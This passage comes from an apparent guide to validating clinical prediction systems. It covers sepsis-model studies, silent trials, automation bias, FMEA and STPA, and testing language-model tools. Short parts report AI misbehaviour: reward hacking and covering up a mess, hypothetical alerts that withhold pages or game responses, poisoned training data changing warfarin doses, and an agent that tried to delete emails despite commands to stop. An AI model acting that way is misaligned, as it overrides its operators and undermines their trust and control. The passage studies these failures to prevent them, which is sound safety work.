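Later work showed how much a model's measured performance depends on when the scores being tested were produced. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults at the same health system. When the researchers used scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, when they used only scores from before a clinician ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently been relying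 on orders that clinicians placed because they already suspected sepsis.

The first version of the Epic sepsis model also performed very differently between hospitals, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations cited by Tuttle and colleagues. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

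Epic released a second version in 2022. As *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, hospitals train it on their own patients' data, and it uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems. The old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the new version's AUCs fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

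The new version is a clear improvement but still has weaknesses. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The model also can't reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count, so the study left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Because its definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, the study could not count untreated cases. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

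### Equal scores, different behaviour

External validation may still fail to distinguish between two models that have learned different things. D'Amour and colleagues, who ran the Google Research experiments on eye and skin images, call this problem underspecification. Many models perform equally well on the training data and the usual test, and nothing in the process favours the one that will behave well when conditions change.

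Suppose A's developers train the alert twice, changing only the random starting numbers, and each version catches 400 of the 500 deteriorations in the test data. The first version relies mainly on the vital signs themselves, while the second relies partly on how often nurses record them. The developers then delete every second set of observations to imitate a short-staffed night. The first version still catches 385 deteriorations, but the second catches only 290. The developers had no reason to prefer either version after the original test, because nobody had specified that the alert should keep working when nurses chart less often.

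Developers can specify such behaviour directly with behavioural tests, each of which checks one thing that the system should do. Often nobody knows the right probability for a patient, but clinicians can say how it should change when the record changes. Tests of this kind are called metamorphic tests. For the alert, a test suite might include these:

| Test | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
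| Obvious case | 34 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation of 82%, very low blood pressure | An alert |
| Irrelevant change | A different patient number | The same probability |
| Change for the worse | Oxygen saturation of 84% instead of 94%, all else equal | A higher probability |
| Missing input | No breathing rate | A visible warning that the prediction is less reliable |

B's team could apply the third test to 5,000 past records by editing each one automatically. If the probability fell in 40 of them, a clinician could read those 40 and look for a pattern. Clinicians should also approve the expected results beforehand, because some plausible rules have exceptions. For example, a rise in oxygen saturation to 99% is usually reassuring, but in some patients with chronic lung disease it may mean they are getting too much oxygen.

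The same method works for images and text. A car's steering should hardly change if testers add light rain to a picture of the road, and a summary of a medical record should not change if they reorder two unrelated notes. Language models may give different answers to the same input, so testers need to run each test several times.

The edited records are not a random sample of B's patients, so passing all 5,000 does not mean that the alert will fail less than once in 1,667 real cases. These tests are useful for rare but dangerous situations. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that an ordinary accuracy score gives a missed stop sign the same weight whether or not a cyclist is crossing. They recommend writing tests for particular situations and ranking them by how much harm a failure would do.

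*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) presents a checklist of 28 tests based on Google's experience with its own systems. The tests check, for example, whether a simpler model would do as well, whether quality is sufficient for every important group, and whether staff can switch back to the previous model. The paper suggests strict limits for each group, such as an error rate that is below 5% and no more than one point worse than the last version's. In a survey of several dozen Google teams, no test was used by more than 80% of them.

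The checklist was meant mainly for models that retrain continuously on live data, such as those that predict ad clicks, and it barely covers people who act on a prediction. Even so, many teams test less than it recommends. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) examined the test code of 11 open-source projects. Developers tested 17 properties across the projects, but they tested only 20% to 30% of these often, mainly correctness, consistency and efficiency. They rarely tested for bias and fairness.

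### Running the system silently

A model can pass every test on stored data and then fail because live data reach it in a different form. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out images but 0.50 in a 2020 silent trial covering 523 kidneys at a Toronto children's hospital, where the model classified every kidney as needing surgery.

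The main cause of the model's weaker performance on the new images was their file format. The training images had been JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, which gave the model different inputs even after the same processing. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. The researchers had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more blockages on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped.

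Kwong and colleagues had used the first trial to find and fix the fault, so it was no longer an independent test. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients. The AUC was 0.91 and sensitivity was 97%, but the model correctly cleared only 54% of kidneys that did not need surgery.

The CHARTwatch team in Toronto also found problems that stored data had not revealed. During the silent period, the hospital switched to a new blood test for heart damage that reported results on a different scale, so the team had to convert them. The team also dropped medications and nurses' notes from the inputs because the database connections were unreliable, which did not reduce accuracy. The silent period was meant to last four months, but the pandemic, which led the hospital to reorganise its wards, extended it by six. According to Pou-Prom and colleagues, the AUC was 0.79 on data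 from the silent period and 0.76 in the first 19 months of use.

A silent trial is also the last chance to measure accuracy before nurses' responses to the alert start to change the outcomes.

But hospitals often use silent trials too narrowly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what had happened to patients in that setting, and there was relatively little discussion of how people would use the system. No formal guidelines exist yet, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), although the CANAIRI project is developing some. B could review the charts of a sample of patients with and without hidden alerts, and ask nurses which alerts would have given them new information.

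### Testing people and system together

A silent trial can't show how nurses will respond to an alert or to the absence of one. People tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. Even the most experienced radiologists were affected, though the size of the effect may differ in practice because the experiment took place outside ordinary clinical work.

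For a ward alert, the greater danger may be that nurses watch patients less closely when it stays silent. Suppose B's nurses notice 60% of deteriorating patients in time without any alert, and that with the alert they respond to 90% of correct warnings. If they watch the other patients as closely as before, the share of deteriorating patients who get help in time is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 84%. If they come to trust the alert and notice only 40% of the patients it misses, the share falls to 80%. Overreliance does more harm when the alert misses more patients. At the higher threshold, where it catches only 55% of cases, the same drop in vigilance lowers the share by 9 points instead of 4.

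B can test for this before any patient is at risk. It could give 30 nurses a set of simulated patients, some with correct alerts, some with false ones, and some who are deteriorating without an alert. Each nurse would see half the cases with the system and half without it, in random order. The main question is whether nurses miss more of the unflagged patients when the system is on. The team can also time the responses and ask nurses what they think a missing alert means. If many think it means the patient is safe, B needs to change the training or the display.

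*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends this kind of testing to check for automation bias, alert fatigue and extra workload. A hospital would begin a pilot only after the system had met its success criteria, and would keep human approval and a tested fallback in place throughout. In a pilot of the alert, for example, B would keep its regular rounds and rehearse what staff do when the software stops.

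### Limited release and randomised trials

CHARTwatch began with two of the ward's seven medical teams in August 2020 and expanded over about six weeks to include the nurses, the palliative care team and the other five medical teams. The gradual rollout let staff report problems while few patients were affected. It could not show whether the alerts helped patients, because the first two teams were not chosen at random and the pandemic was changing care at the same time.

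A randomised trial can show whether a system improves outcomes for patients. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested a system that uses nurses' records to warn of a patient's deterioration. According to Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the model looks at how often and when nurses check a patient, since they check more often when they are worried. In this cluster trial, the researchers randomised groups instead of individual patients. Liu reports that across 60,893 hospital encounters, the risk of dying in hospital at any given moment was 35.6% lower in the group with the system. Average stays were also more than half a day shorter, according to AMIA, an association for medical informatics. These are the figures as first reported, and the researchers have since published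 a correction.

Critics faulted the first Epic model for detecting clinicians' suspicions, but CONCERN is designed to detect them so that it can alert the rest of the team to a nurse's worry they may not know about. An accuracy test could not have shown whether this would help patients, so the trial was necessary.

One favourable trial does not establish that such alerts work in general. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined randomised trials of systems that monitor patients for deterioration outside intensive care. The odds of death with predictive models were 1.22 times those under standard care, but the 95% interval ran from 0.61 to 2.31, so the models could have greatly reduced or increased deaths. The odds of transfer to intensive care were about the same (0.95, 95% interval 0.58 to 1.52). The mortality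 analysis used only 13,716 observations from six trials, too few to have included all of CONCERN, and Yin and colleagues rated their confidence in the results as very low. They suggest that the effect may depend on how the hospital presents and responds to alerts as well as on the model.

Trials of other systems have mostly been favourable. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial with 15,965 patients in which a model read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. The trial met its primary outcome. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found that 70 of 86 trials reported positive primary results. Researchers are probably less likely to publish disappointing trials, so the real success rate may be lower. Most products never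 reach a trial. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers found only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

### Cost and delay

The usual objection to this testing is its cost, and hospitals often can't afford randomised trials. Suppose 2% of B's patients die in hospital, and the alert might reduce this to 1.6%. A trial would need about 17,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 2,000 admissions a month, it would take 17 months, and longer if B randomised wards instead of patients. *AI as an intervention* acknowledges the expense and recommends using silent trials and past records to choose the best candidate first.

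B can also get some of the benefits of a trial with little extra effort. If it plans to introduce the alert on a few wards at a time anyway, it can choose the order of the wards at random, which is called a stepped-wedge trial. At each stage, B can compare the wards that have the alert with those still waiting, and every ward eventually gets it. B would probably have too few patients to detect a change in deaths, but it could measure how soon deteriorating patients get treatment.

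A more serious objection is that testing delays an alert that might help patients. In a six-month silent trial, about 240 patients would deteriorate without an alert. If the alert would save one in 100 of them, two or three would die because of the wait. But B doesn't yet know that the alert works, and releasing one that doesn't would take nurses away from other patients and might make the nurses less watchful.

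The wait can also be shorter than six months, because some questions need fewer than 12,300 live admissions. A fault in the data feed usually shows up quickly, and a model that classifies every kidney as needing surgery can be spotted within a few dozen cases. B could run the alert silently for a month to confirm that live inputs match its stored records, then estimate sensitivity mostly from the past year's admissions, reconstructing the data the system would have had at each moment. This works only if wards and record-keeping have not changed much since then.

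A small hospital may never have enough cases of its own, but it could pool its results with those of similar hospitals if they all use the same version, threshold and definition of deterioration. It could then use its own silent trial mainly to check the data feed and the number of alerts. When the vendor updates the model, the hospital can rerun the behavioural tests and the test on past records in about a day, and repeat the slower tests only if the results have changed or the update affects what nurses see.

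## Listing and ranking the ways it can fail

A silent trial can reveal failures that nobody expected, but most tests check only for failures that somebody has already thought of. A catalogue of failure modes gives hospital B's validation team more failures to test for, prevent or watch for. Suppose one entry describes systems that give patients low scores when data are missing. The team can delete a blood test from 1,000 past records and see how often the invented alert's score falls. It can also set the software to withhold the score when the test is missing, and after launch it can count missing tests every day.

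### What the catalogues cover

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early and influential list of five kinds of accident, based on reasoning about where a design can go wrong. Its example was a fictional cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (a side effect) or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it (reward hacking). The robot might throw out someone's belongings because its owner can't check every decision (a lack of scalable oversight). It might also put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out new methods (unsafe exploration), or use habits learned in an office on a factory floor (distribution shift). The paper deliberately left out security, privacy and fairness.

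Challen and colleagues took over these five problems in 2019 and added six from clinical practice. They also wrote 14 control questions for hospitals. The table gives one question for each issue that has any, with invented examples from the alert:

| Issue | How it might affect the alert | Control question |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | B's patients differ from A's | Has anyone tested it in varied places, record systems and populations? |
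| Insensitivity to impact | It treats a miss as no worse than a false alert | Does it err on the side of caution when a mistake could do great harm? |
| Black-box decisions | Nobody can tell why it flagged a patient | Can people interpret its predictions? |
| Unsafe failure mode | It gives a low score when data are missing | Does it estimate its own confidence? |
| Automation complacency | A busy nurse stops checking unflagged patients | How do clinicians learn how certain a prediction is? |
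| Outmoded practice | A new treatment makes its training data obsolete | Can it cope with a sudden change in practice? |
| Self-fulfilling prediction | Staff give up on patients with very high scores | Which existing practices does it reinforce? |
| Negative side effects | Other patients get less care | None |
| Reward hacking | It pages only when nurses are free, to get more answers | None |
| Unsafe exploration | It withholds alerts to see what happens | None |
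| Unscalable oversight | It needs more checking than staff have time for | None |

Half of the 14 questions are about distribution shift, including the quality of labels. None cover the last four issues, which Challen and colleagues expected mainly in systems that keep learning during use. B's alert doesn't keep learning, but if the vendor offered a version that did, B would need its own questions about these issues.

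Both lists barely cover systems that never worked. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, started from a journalists' collection of more than 800 controversies and selected 283 in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a system can do. Attempts to infer criminality from a person's face are impossible tasks, and no amount of testing or retraining would fix them.

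One of the engineering cases began with cheating on English tests that foreign students took for British visas. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who sat the test for someone else. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results but started cancelling visas. Of the 12,500 people who appealed their immigration decisions, 3,600 won. A reviewer who asked whether 97% of test-takers could plausibly be under suspicion would have had reason to stop the process.

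Other catalogues cover deliberate attacks. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) listed 11 kinds of attack and six unintended failures, and revised the list after trying it with teams at Microsoft and 23 outside partners. Seven of the 11 attacks need no unauthorised access, so ordinary passwords and permissions offer little protection. In one example, researchers corrupted the training data of a model that set doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents clots. They added false records at a rate of 8%, which changed the dose by 75% for half of the patients.

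Microsoft also worked with MITRE, an American nonprofit, and 11 other organisations on a 2020 catalogue of attacks that later became MITRE ATLAS (Microsoft, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). New versions of ATLAS now come out monthly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. ATLAS covers only attacks, so it would not prompt anyone at B to ask about a missing blood test.

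The 2025 whitepaper introduced a separate list for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. That list relied largely on interviews and on working out possible attacks in advance. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revised it after the company's testers had spent a year attacking deployed agents. The tests confirmed some predictions, disproved others and revealed failures nobody had anticipated. The new version adds seven categories. Few of them apply to an alert that can only send pages, but they would matter if the vendor added an agent that could order blood tests.

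### What incident databases can and cannot tell

Incident databases record harms that people have reported from systems in use. The best known, the AI Incident Database, added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and its entry numbers now run past 1,600, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). More than a third of the new entries concern scams or political influence. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. For example, many of the new entries come from Kosovo because Atherton searched the local news there.

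Most entries in the incident database come from the media. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, points out that this leaves out unreported cases and gives too much weight to large, English-speaking companies. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the news reach the database. If a ward alert failed to go off for a dying patient, the failure would probably not make the news, because the death would look like any other.

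Counting entries over time is also misleading. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often that use does harm. If reports double from 20 to 40 while use grows from one million to four million cases, the rate of harm has halved, provided people report as readily as before. Entries also differ greatly in how many cases they cover. When Mengesha and colleagues searched for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

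*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes entries in incident databases as mostly high-level, which is enough for spotting trends but not for finding causes. The classifications can also be uncertain. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that classifies incidents with a language model, and a pilot that compared its output with human reviewers' classifications on just ten reports. B can therefore get ideas about possible failures from these databases, but it shouldn't use them to estimate probabilities.

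### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts from the hospital's own process. Aerospace companies and carmakers use it widely, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, set out five steps, which B could apply to the alert like this:

1. Choose a process. B picks everything from the nurse's first observations to the visit after an alert.
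2. Assemble a team whose members know different parts of it, such as nurses, a doctor, a laboratory technician and a software engineer.
3. Draw the process as a flowchart, and list how each step could fail, why, and with what effect.
4. Score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores.
5. Decide what to change, and score the failure again.

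The team might notice that a blood test result can be missing when the software collects its inputs, because the laboratory is running late. The software fills in a normal value, the model scores the patient as low-risk, and no alert goes out. The team gives this failure a severity of 9, because the patient could die, and guesses an occurrence of 4. It rates the difficulty of detection as 8, because the score looks like any other low score. The product is 9 × 4 × 8, or 288. If the software displayed "blood test missing" instead of a score, the difficulty of detection might fall to 2 and the product to 72.

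These are the scores for that failure and three others, all invented:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses round breathing rates, so scores are slightly off | 4 | 9 | 9 | 324 |
| The software fills in a missing blood test as normal | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
| A page goes to the wrong ward | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Alerts repeat for a patient already in treatment | 3 | 6 | 4 | 72 |

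Ranking the failures by their products puts the rounding first, although the missing blood test is far more likely to kill someone. It also places paging the wrong ward, which could leave a dying patient without help, no higher than a nuisance.

The trouble comes from multiplying numbers that only indicate an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues, drawing on earlier engineering work, point out that the thousand possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products, and that 24 of the combinations give 72. A one-point disagreement can also change the product by very different amounts, depending on the other two scores. If those are both 8, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64. If they are 3 and 8, raising severity from 8 to 9 adds only 24, although that change matters more to the patient.

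A simple alternative is to rank by severity first, then occurrence, then difficulty of detection. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, did this at an English cancer centre by subtracting 1 from each score and writing the results as a three-digit number. With this method, the missing blood test becomes 837, the misdirected page 813, the rounding 388 and the repeated alerts 253.

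At the cancer centre, the failure with the highest product, 400, was coaching a patient's breathing when it was unnecessary. It was not in the top ten when failures were ranked by severity first. Giving radiotherapy to the wrong patient had a product of only 40, because it was rare and easy to catch, but it ranked near the top by severity.

Ranking by severity first has a different problem, because a catastrophe that might happen once in a century always outranks a serious injury that happens every week. B could avoid both problems by requiring a response to every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its other scores, and discussing the rest case by case.

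### How much FMEA finds

Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the incidents. Of the nine they missed, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. At the cancer centre, the analysis had covered 25 of 38 reported incidents. Six of the other 13 were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and two were failures to take a scheduled image. Staff report only some incidents, so neither comparison measures everything the teams overlooked.

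The scores were less reliable than the lists. At the cancer centre, team members' scores for half of the 34 initial failures differed by more than five points on at least one ten-point scale, and the team had to meet to agree on them. Shebl's teams expected most of their failures to happen at least once a month, but staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Hospitals also use different cut-offs and scales, so B can't compare its 288 with another hospital's number. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods* covers some hospitals that counted a product above 65 as high-risk and others that required more than 150 or 212.5, partly because their scales differed.

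The analysis at the cancer centre took about 30 hours of staff time, nearly half of it from the person who prepared the first draft. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite a much more detailed radiotherapy analysis that took 258 hours and listed 409 failures. For the alert, a short analysis that B repeats after a few months of use would probably be more useful than a single long one.

### Analysing the whole control loop

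System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, looks for danger in how the parts of a system control one another. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. In the alert's loop, nurses enter observations, the model scores them, the software pages a nurse, the nurse treats the patient, and the next observations show the result. Ashmore and colleagues describe a similar loop for autonomous systems, in which software also chooses the action and carries it out.

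The analysts then ask how each control action could be unsafe. For the action "page the nurse", B's answers might be:

| Way to be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when needed | A missing blood test keeps the score low |
| It happens when it does harm | A false alert calls the only nurse away from a sicker patient |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff entered the observations two hours late |
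| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The software silences a patient's pages, and the patient then gets worse again |

Finally, they work out what could cause each one. This can reveal dangers that arise when nothing has broken. For example, if nurses rely too heavily on the alert and check unflagged patients less often, the model gets fewer observations of those patients and is more likely to miss one who is getting worse. The lack of alerts then reassures the nurses further. An FMEA that considers one faulty component at a time could easily miss this, since the software is working as designed and each nurse is making a reasonable choice.

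Counting the dangers each method lists is a poor way to compare them, because an analyst can always split one failure into five. Published FMEAs of radiosurgery, a form of precisely aimed radiotherapy, list from 86 to 409 dangers. The incidents that teams using a method failed to anticipate are more informative. Many of those the FMEA teams missed were omissions and delays, which STPA's questions cover directly. Neither study also applied STPA to the same process, so an STPA team might have missed them too. But B can ask STPA's four questions about each step of its FMEA flowchart in an afternoon, which seems worth doing to cover a known gap.

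### Failing safely

Some failures will happen anyway, so B has to decide what the alert should do when it can't give a sensible answer. Challen and colleagues recommend that a system refuse to predict when its confidence is low, it has too little information, or the case is unlike its training data. Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, give the example of a system that looks for torn knee ligaments in scans. Metal implants from earlier surgery can distort the image, and the system should then ask a person to check the scan. They add that asking too often causes alarm fatigue.

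Abstaining reduces coverage, the share of cases for which the system gives an answer. Suppose B checks its past records and finds that 1,500 of every 10,000 admissions lack the blood test. Of the 200 patients who deteriorate, 40 lack the test. The alert catches 20 of those 40 when the software fills in a normal value, and 140 of the 160 who have the test.

If the alert gives no score without the test, its coverage falls to 85%. It then catches only 140 of the 200 patients it should catch, or 70%, unless somebody follows up the patients without a score. Among the patients it scores, its sensitivity is 140 out of 160, or 88%, which looks like an improvement on 80%. B should therefore calculate sensitivity over all patients, including those without a score.

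If B asked nurses to get the missing test done, and the alert then worked as well for these patients as for the others, it would catch 35 of the 40. But the requests would add about ten interruptions a day to the roughly 11 alerts at A's threshold. If every request and alert required a visit, the total would exceed B's limit of 20 visits.

B can reduce the number of requests by having the software calculate the score twice, with the lowest and the highest plausible test result. If neither would trigger an alert, or both would, the test is unlikely to change the decision. Suppose this is true for 1,000 of the 1,500:

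| Response to a missing test | Deteriorating patients caught, of 200 | Requests to nurses | Coverage before the test arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a normal value | 160 | 0 | 100% |
| Give no score | 140 | 0 | 85% |
| Give no score, and request the test | 175 | 1,500 | 85% |
| Request the test only if it could change the decision | 175 | 500 | 95% |

The last two rows hold only if the results arrive in time, and the last also requires sensible scores between the two extremes. These records would also correct the FMEA. Twenty missed patients in 10,000 admissions is about four a month at B. On the scale that Shebl's teams used, 8 meant about once a month, so the occurrence score should be at least 8 instead of 4, which raises the product to at least 576.

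Low confidence is a less dependable reason to abstain than missing data. Challen and colleagues warn that a usually reliable system may still produce high-confidence outputs for unfamiliar cases. B therefore needs some checks that do not rely on the model, such as a rule that withholds a score for any patient outside the intended population.

A fault that affects everyone, such as a broken connection to the laboratory, calls for a different response. The software should send one alarm to the technical staff and tell the wards to go back to their old procedure, instead of sending hundreds of requests to nurses. If B normally gets 11 alerts a day at random times, a day with none almost certainly means a fault too, because chance alone would produce such a day less than once in 40,000 days.

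The hospital can go back to its old procedure only if it still has one. If B has cut its regular rounds because the alert seemed to make them unnecessary, patients will get less care during a breakdown than they did before B bought the system. The people who take over also need the authority to disagree with the software. Raji and colleagues describe a formula that Idaho used to set limits on aid for people with disabilities. Its developers had discarded two-thirds of the historical records because of errors, and some people's aid fell drastically. When those people appealed, the officials who heard their cases said they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result.

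### Failures missing from every list

A team can fill in every row and still miss ways the system could fail. The FMEA teams failed to foresee a third or more of the reported incidents, and Microsoft had to add seven categories to its list for agents after 14 months. Lists also reflect what seemed realistic when people wrote them. In 2022, Raji and colleagues called it extremely premature to worry about losing control of highly intelligent agents. In 2026, the AI Incident Database added a report of a much smaller loss of control, in which an agent tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite commands to stop.

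Catalogues can also include failures that have not happened yet. Amodei and colleagues used an imaginary robot to describe reward hacking years before general-purpose models began exploiting flaws in how people scored them. They reasoned from how designers set objectives, and B can reason from its own flowchart in the same way. Language models may also help. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, medical physicists and software developers each asked a model of their choice for failures that earlier analyses had not captured. They left the prompts unstandardised to get as many different suggestions as possible. Staff still have to judge whether each suggested failure could happen on their wards.

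B can also roughly estimate how many failures are missing by having two teams list them separately. Suppose one team lists 30 failures, the other lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If its 24 failures are also 60% of all failures, there are about 40 in total. The two teams have listed 36 between them, so about four are missing. The real number missing is probably higher, because a failure that is hard for one team to imagine tends to be hard for the other.

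Some protections work even against failures that nobody listed. Nurses can call a doctor whatever the score, a named person on each shift can switch the alert off, and B can review the records of every patient who deteriorates without an alert. Each review may also reveal failures to add to the list. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failures to their own list after comparing it with the incidents staff had reported.

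## When the system is built on a general-purpose model

The invented alert does only one job, turning a fixed list of measurements into a probability, and hospital B can ask hospital A about the records used to develop it. Many newer systems instead use a general-purpose model, usually a large language model that a vendor rents from its developer and directs with written instructions called a prompt. Suppose the alert's vendor offers an add-on in which a rented language model reads the patient's record whenever the alert pages a nurse, then writes a five-line summary of what has changed.

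B can write a statement of intended use for the summaries, run them silently and list their failure modes, as it did for the alert. But four things are different, and each needs a substitute check:

| | Alert | Summary tool | Substitute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A's records, which A has described | Largely undisclosed | The developer's documents and the contract |
| Inputs | A fixed list of measurements | Any text in the record | A private test set of B's own cases |
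| Outputs | The same number for the same input | Different wording, and sometimes different facts | Repeated runs and reworded inputs |
| Updates | The vendor makes them | The model's developer can make them too | A fixed version, and new tests after every change |

### Training data that B can't inspect

B can't get a provenance record like A's for a large language model, but it can read the developer's model card and ask for conditions in the contract. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) lists questions that a hospital could also ask, including whether the developer can discontinue the model, restrict its use in health care, keep or train on the data customers send, or cut off access. B would have to get the answers through the vendor, which holds the contract with the developer.

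All of this depends on the developer's word, and B can't reliably check it by testing the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that such tests can neither confirm nor rule out that a developer trained on a particular record. The paper proposes a cryptographic proof for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. The vendor commits to its data in advance, then proves that the finished model came from them. In the paper's experiments, checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second, but producing it took 17 to 31 seconds per training step, or roughly five to nine hours for 1,000 steps. With this proof, B could verify that the vendor had fine-tuned the model on the records it declared, but would learn nothing about the original training data.

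### A private test set

Undisclosed training data also make published test scores hard to interpret. If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the internet, the training data may include them, a problem researchers call contamination. The model can then score well by reproducing the answers.

B can avoid most of this problem by testing the tool on its own cases. It might take 300 past admissions and ask two clinicians to list the facts that each summary must include and the mistakes that would be dangerous. The set needs to stay private, and even unpublished cases may end up in the training data for the next version of the model if B sends them to a service that may train on customers' data. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eval Factsheets* that outsiders can't easily reproduce results based on private data. B should also hold back half of the cases until the end, so that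 the vendor can't fit its prompt to them.

Even a good test set covers only a small part of what the tool will receive. The alert's software can reject a temperature of 98.6°C, but a range check can't establish whether a doctor's note makes sense. The note may contain the doctor's own abbreviations, a pasted email or a sentence about the patient's brother. Even if none of the 300 summaries contained a dangerous mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about three a month at 11 alerts a day. B can add difficult cases, such as two patients with the same surname on one ward, and score them separately.

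The answer key needs checking too. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve models in its comparison answered incorrectly. Of the three it reproduces, one refers to a figure missing from the dataset, one has a garbled "correct" option, and in the third every model chose to call for help but the key's answer was a pulse check. No clinician has ruled on these questions, so they are only suspected to be faulty. B could use the same method to find faulty cases in its own set but, as with A's labels, it should also review some cases where the models' answers matched the key.

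B should run these tests on the whole tool, including the software that selects which notes to send to the model. If that software sends only the last 48 hours of notes, an allergy recorded on the first day never reaches it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the car or drone built around it behaves correctly.

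### Testing for consistency

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely word. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found that answers from models accessed through cloud services varied somewhat from run to run at temperature zero.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answered 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The exam was built from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the drop may be smaller on ordinary work. Still, a hospital that saw only the single-try scores would expect far fewer failures than it would get.

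Small error rates also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 independent steps, each with a 98% chance of success. It completes all of them with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so it fails about one task in three. To succeed in 95% of tasks, it would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time. Real steps are rarely independent. An early mistake can spoil every later step, while an agent that checks its work may catch some mistakes.

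Repeated tries at the same question are not independent either. *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests models on changes in land shown by satellite images, put 226 questions to each model three times. These percentages follow from its counts:

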